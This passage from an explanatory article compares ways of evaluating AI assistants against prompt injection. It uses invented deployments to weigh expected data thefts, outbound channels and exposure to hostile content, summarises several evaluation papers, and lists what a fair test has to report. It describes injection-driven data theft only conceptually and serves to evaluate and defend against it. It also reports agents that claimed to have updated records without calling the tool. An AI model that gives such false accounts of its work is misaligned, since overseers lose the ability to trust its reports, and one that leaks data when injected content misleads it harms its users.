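| Hostile items read in a year | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that each one misleads the model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Outbound channel | None | Open | Open |
| Expected thefts in a year | 0 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Share of ordinary tasks completed | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Average of task success and resistance | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.935 |
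| Prompts go to a model provider | No | No | Yes |

The expected number of thefts is the number of hostile items multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, assuming that every successful injection leads to a theft if the assistant has an outbound channel. For B this is 50 × 0.30 = 15. For A it is zero because A has no outbound channel.

A and B both score 0.70 on resistance, which is 1 minus the chance that a hostile item misleads the model. B completes more tasks because it can search the web, which raises its average from 0.65 to 0.70. B therefore ranks above A, even though B has 15 thefts a year and A has none.

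A and B have the same resistance, and B completes more tasks, so B scores higher under any weighting that counts task success. The score also needs to include either the number of thefts or both the amount of hostile text and the state of the outbound channel.

C has the highest average and a tenth as many thefts as B, but over 50 attempts in a year it still has a 78% chance of at least one theft (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). It also sends every prompt to a provider, which neither the average nor the number of thefts measures.

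Changing B's setup could help as much as changing its model. If its owner limited it to a few trusted sites and it read 5 hostile items a year instead of 50, its expected thefts would fall to 1.5, the same as C's. Closing B's outbound channel would reduce expected thefts to zero, but B would lose its web search. In both cases, the model's resistance would still be 0.70.

Zhao also argues that a claim about reliability should specify the users and the conditions of use, because two people can run the same program and see different rates of ordinary failures if they give it different work. For example, a model that handles English mail well but often misreads Portuguese would be reliable for some users and frustrating for others.

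### The case for a single score

People still have good reasons to want one number. Most users won't read a page of measurements before they install an assistant, and an organisation comparing twenty products needs a way to shorten the list. A fixed formula makes it harder for vendors to advertise only their best result. It also helps developers notice when an update has made a model worse, and Zhao accepts this use of benchmarks.

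*aiXamine* provides some evidence that overall scores are informative. Deniz and colleagues tried 10,000 random sets of weights, and one of four models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B or Claude Haiku 4.5) ranked first in 82% of them. Across all the models they tested, the resulting rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.775 with the equal-weight ranking, which means that about 89% of model pairs kept their order. A buyer could reasonably use the overall score to reject weak models and then look more closely at the strong ones.

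This defence works for models tested under identical conditions. It is much weaker for deployment options, which differ in what they read and where they send data. A score could include those differences, for instance by counting expected thefts, but someone would then have to decide how many completed tasks offset one stolen document.

### Minimum requirements first

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a way to handle both problems. They compare whole deployments, with their models, memory, tools and human checks, and they set limits before they calculate a score. A deployment that breaks a limit on privacy, severe failures, delay or computing resources is out, however useful it is. Those that remain get a score for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency (RADE), which in money terms is

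net value = value of completed work − cost of computing, retries, human review and expected damage

Net value subtracts costs from the value of correct answers, because dividing by costs would reward systems that do very little very cheaply. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1. One system answers 20% of requests correctly at $0.01 per request, and another answers 90% correctly at $0.10. Value divided by cost is 20 for the first and 9 for the second, so the first looks better. Net value per request is $0.19 for the first and $0.80 for the second, which favors the second, as most people would.

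The same calculation shows how the invented options depend on the price of a theft. Suppose that each assistant gets 1,000 tasks a year, each completed task is worth £1, and running costs are negligible. If L is the damage in pounds from one theft, the yearly values are:

- A: 600
- B: 700 − 15L
- C: 900 − 1.5L

| Damage per theft | Ranking by net value |
|---|---|
| Less than £6.67 | C, B, A |
| £6.67 to £200 | C, A, B |
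| More than £200 | A, C, B |

C is the best choice if the stolen data is a shopping list, but A is probably better if it is business plans. Abbas and colleagues, however, treat the disclosure of sensitive personal data as a harm to limit, which no amount of convenience can offset.

Suppose a user with medical records on the computer will accept at most a 5% chance of any theft in a year. A meets that limit, but B and C do not. For C to meet it with 50 hostile items a year, the attack success rate per item would have to fall from 3% to about 0.1%. C's owner could instead remove the outbound channel or keep the records out of C's reach.

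*RADE* also separately limits how much private data leaves the permitted boundary. This limit covers C's other drawback, which is that its provider receives every prompt even if nobody ever steals anything from C. A lawyer whose client has forbidden that can't use C for the client's work, but might accept it for planning a holiday.

*RADE* is a conceptual paper with no new measurements, and the limits it uses are still value judgements. A company that sets its own limits can choose ones its product meets. Abbas and colleagues therefore want companies to publish and justify their limits, and not to set them alone. They also want the limits on severe harm to be met for each affected group, because a good average could hide a high failure rate for speakers of one language.

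Strict limits are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts, all of which fail. Few people could run that test at home, so most will have to rely on published results for a similar setup or choose an arrangement that doesn't depend on how often the model resists attacks, such as closing the outbound channel.

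Rabanser and colleagues also recommend minimum requirements and suggest making them stricter as an agent gets more freedom. An assistant that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. By this standard, the same model could qualify to draft replies but not to send them.

### What a fair comparison must state

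For the deployments that pass, *RADE* recommends publishing a profile with eight parts: useful work done, ability to recognise uncertain cases, failures by severity, resources used, human labour, changes after updates, rules for memory, and the quality of the evidence behind answers. A buyer could use it to answer most questions about ordinary use. But no part covers outbound channels or the amount of hostile text an assistant reads, both of which were decisive in the invented example.

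A comparison of local and networked assistants needs at least the following:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, quantisation, harness and settings | Most of the successful attacks that *INFUSE* repeated in another harness failed there |
| Who receives prompts, memories and logs, and how long they keep them | An attack success rate leaves out data that the user sends by design |
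| What untrusted content the assistant reads, and how much | Exposure separated A from B, which used the same model |
| Every outbound channel, and which actions need approval | Without a channel, a successful injection can't send data to the attacker |
| Who attacked, how often, and whether they could adapt | GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and people in 13% |
| What counted as a success, and how many tests there were | No successes in 10 tests is much weaker evidence than none in 6,000 |
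| Ordinary tasks completed with the defences on | A defence can stop attacks by stopping the assistant from working |
| Failures by severity | A wrong date and a leaked diagnosis shouldn't count equally |
| How often people must approve, correct or repeat the work | A cheap assistant may need a lot of supervision |
| The date of the test, and any updates since | A provider can change a hosted model without notice |

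Testers should take these facts from the assistant's logs as well as its answers. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) found agents that claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool that does so. Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the testing software, but others can easily check a log of tool calls.

A comparison should mark unknown entries as unknown, as Chung and Badhe did in their audit of assistants built into operating systems. Filling the gaps with averages would reward companies for not disclosing information.

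To find out what difference the model's location makes, the tester also has to keep everything else the same. That means running one open-weight model both at home and on a provider's server, with the same precision, harness, memory, tools and attacks.
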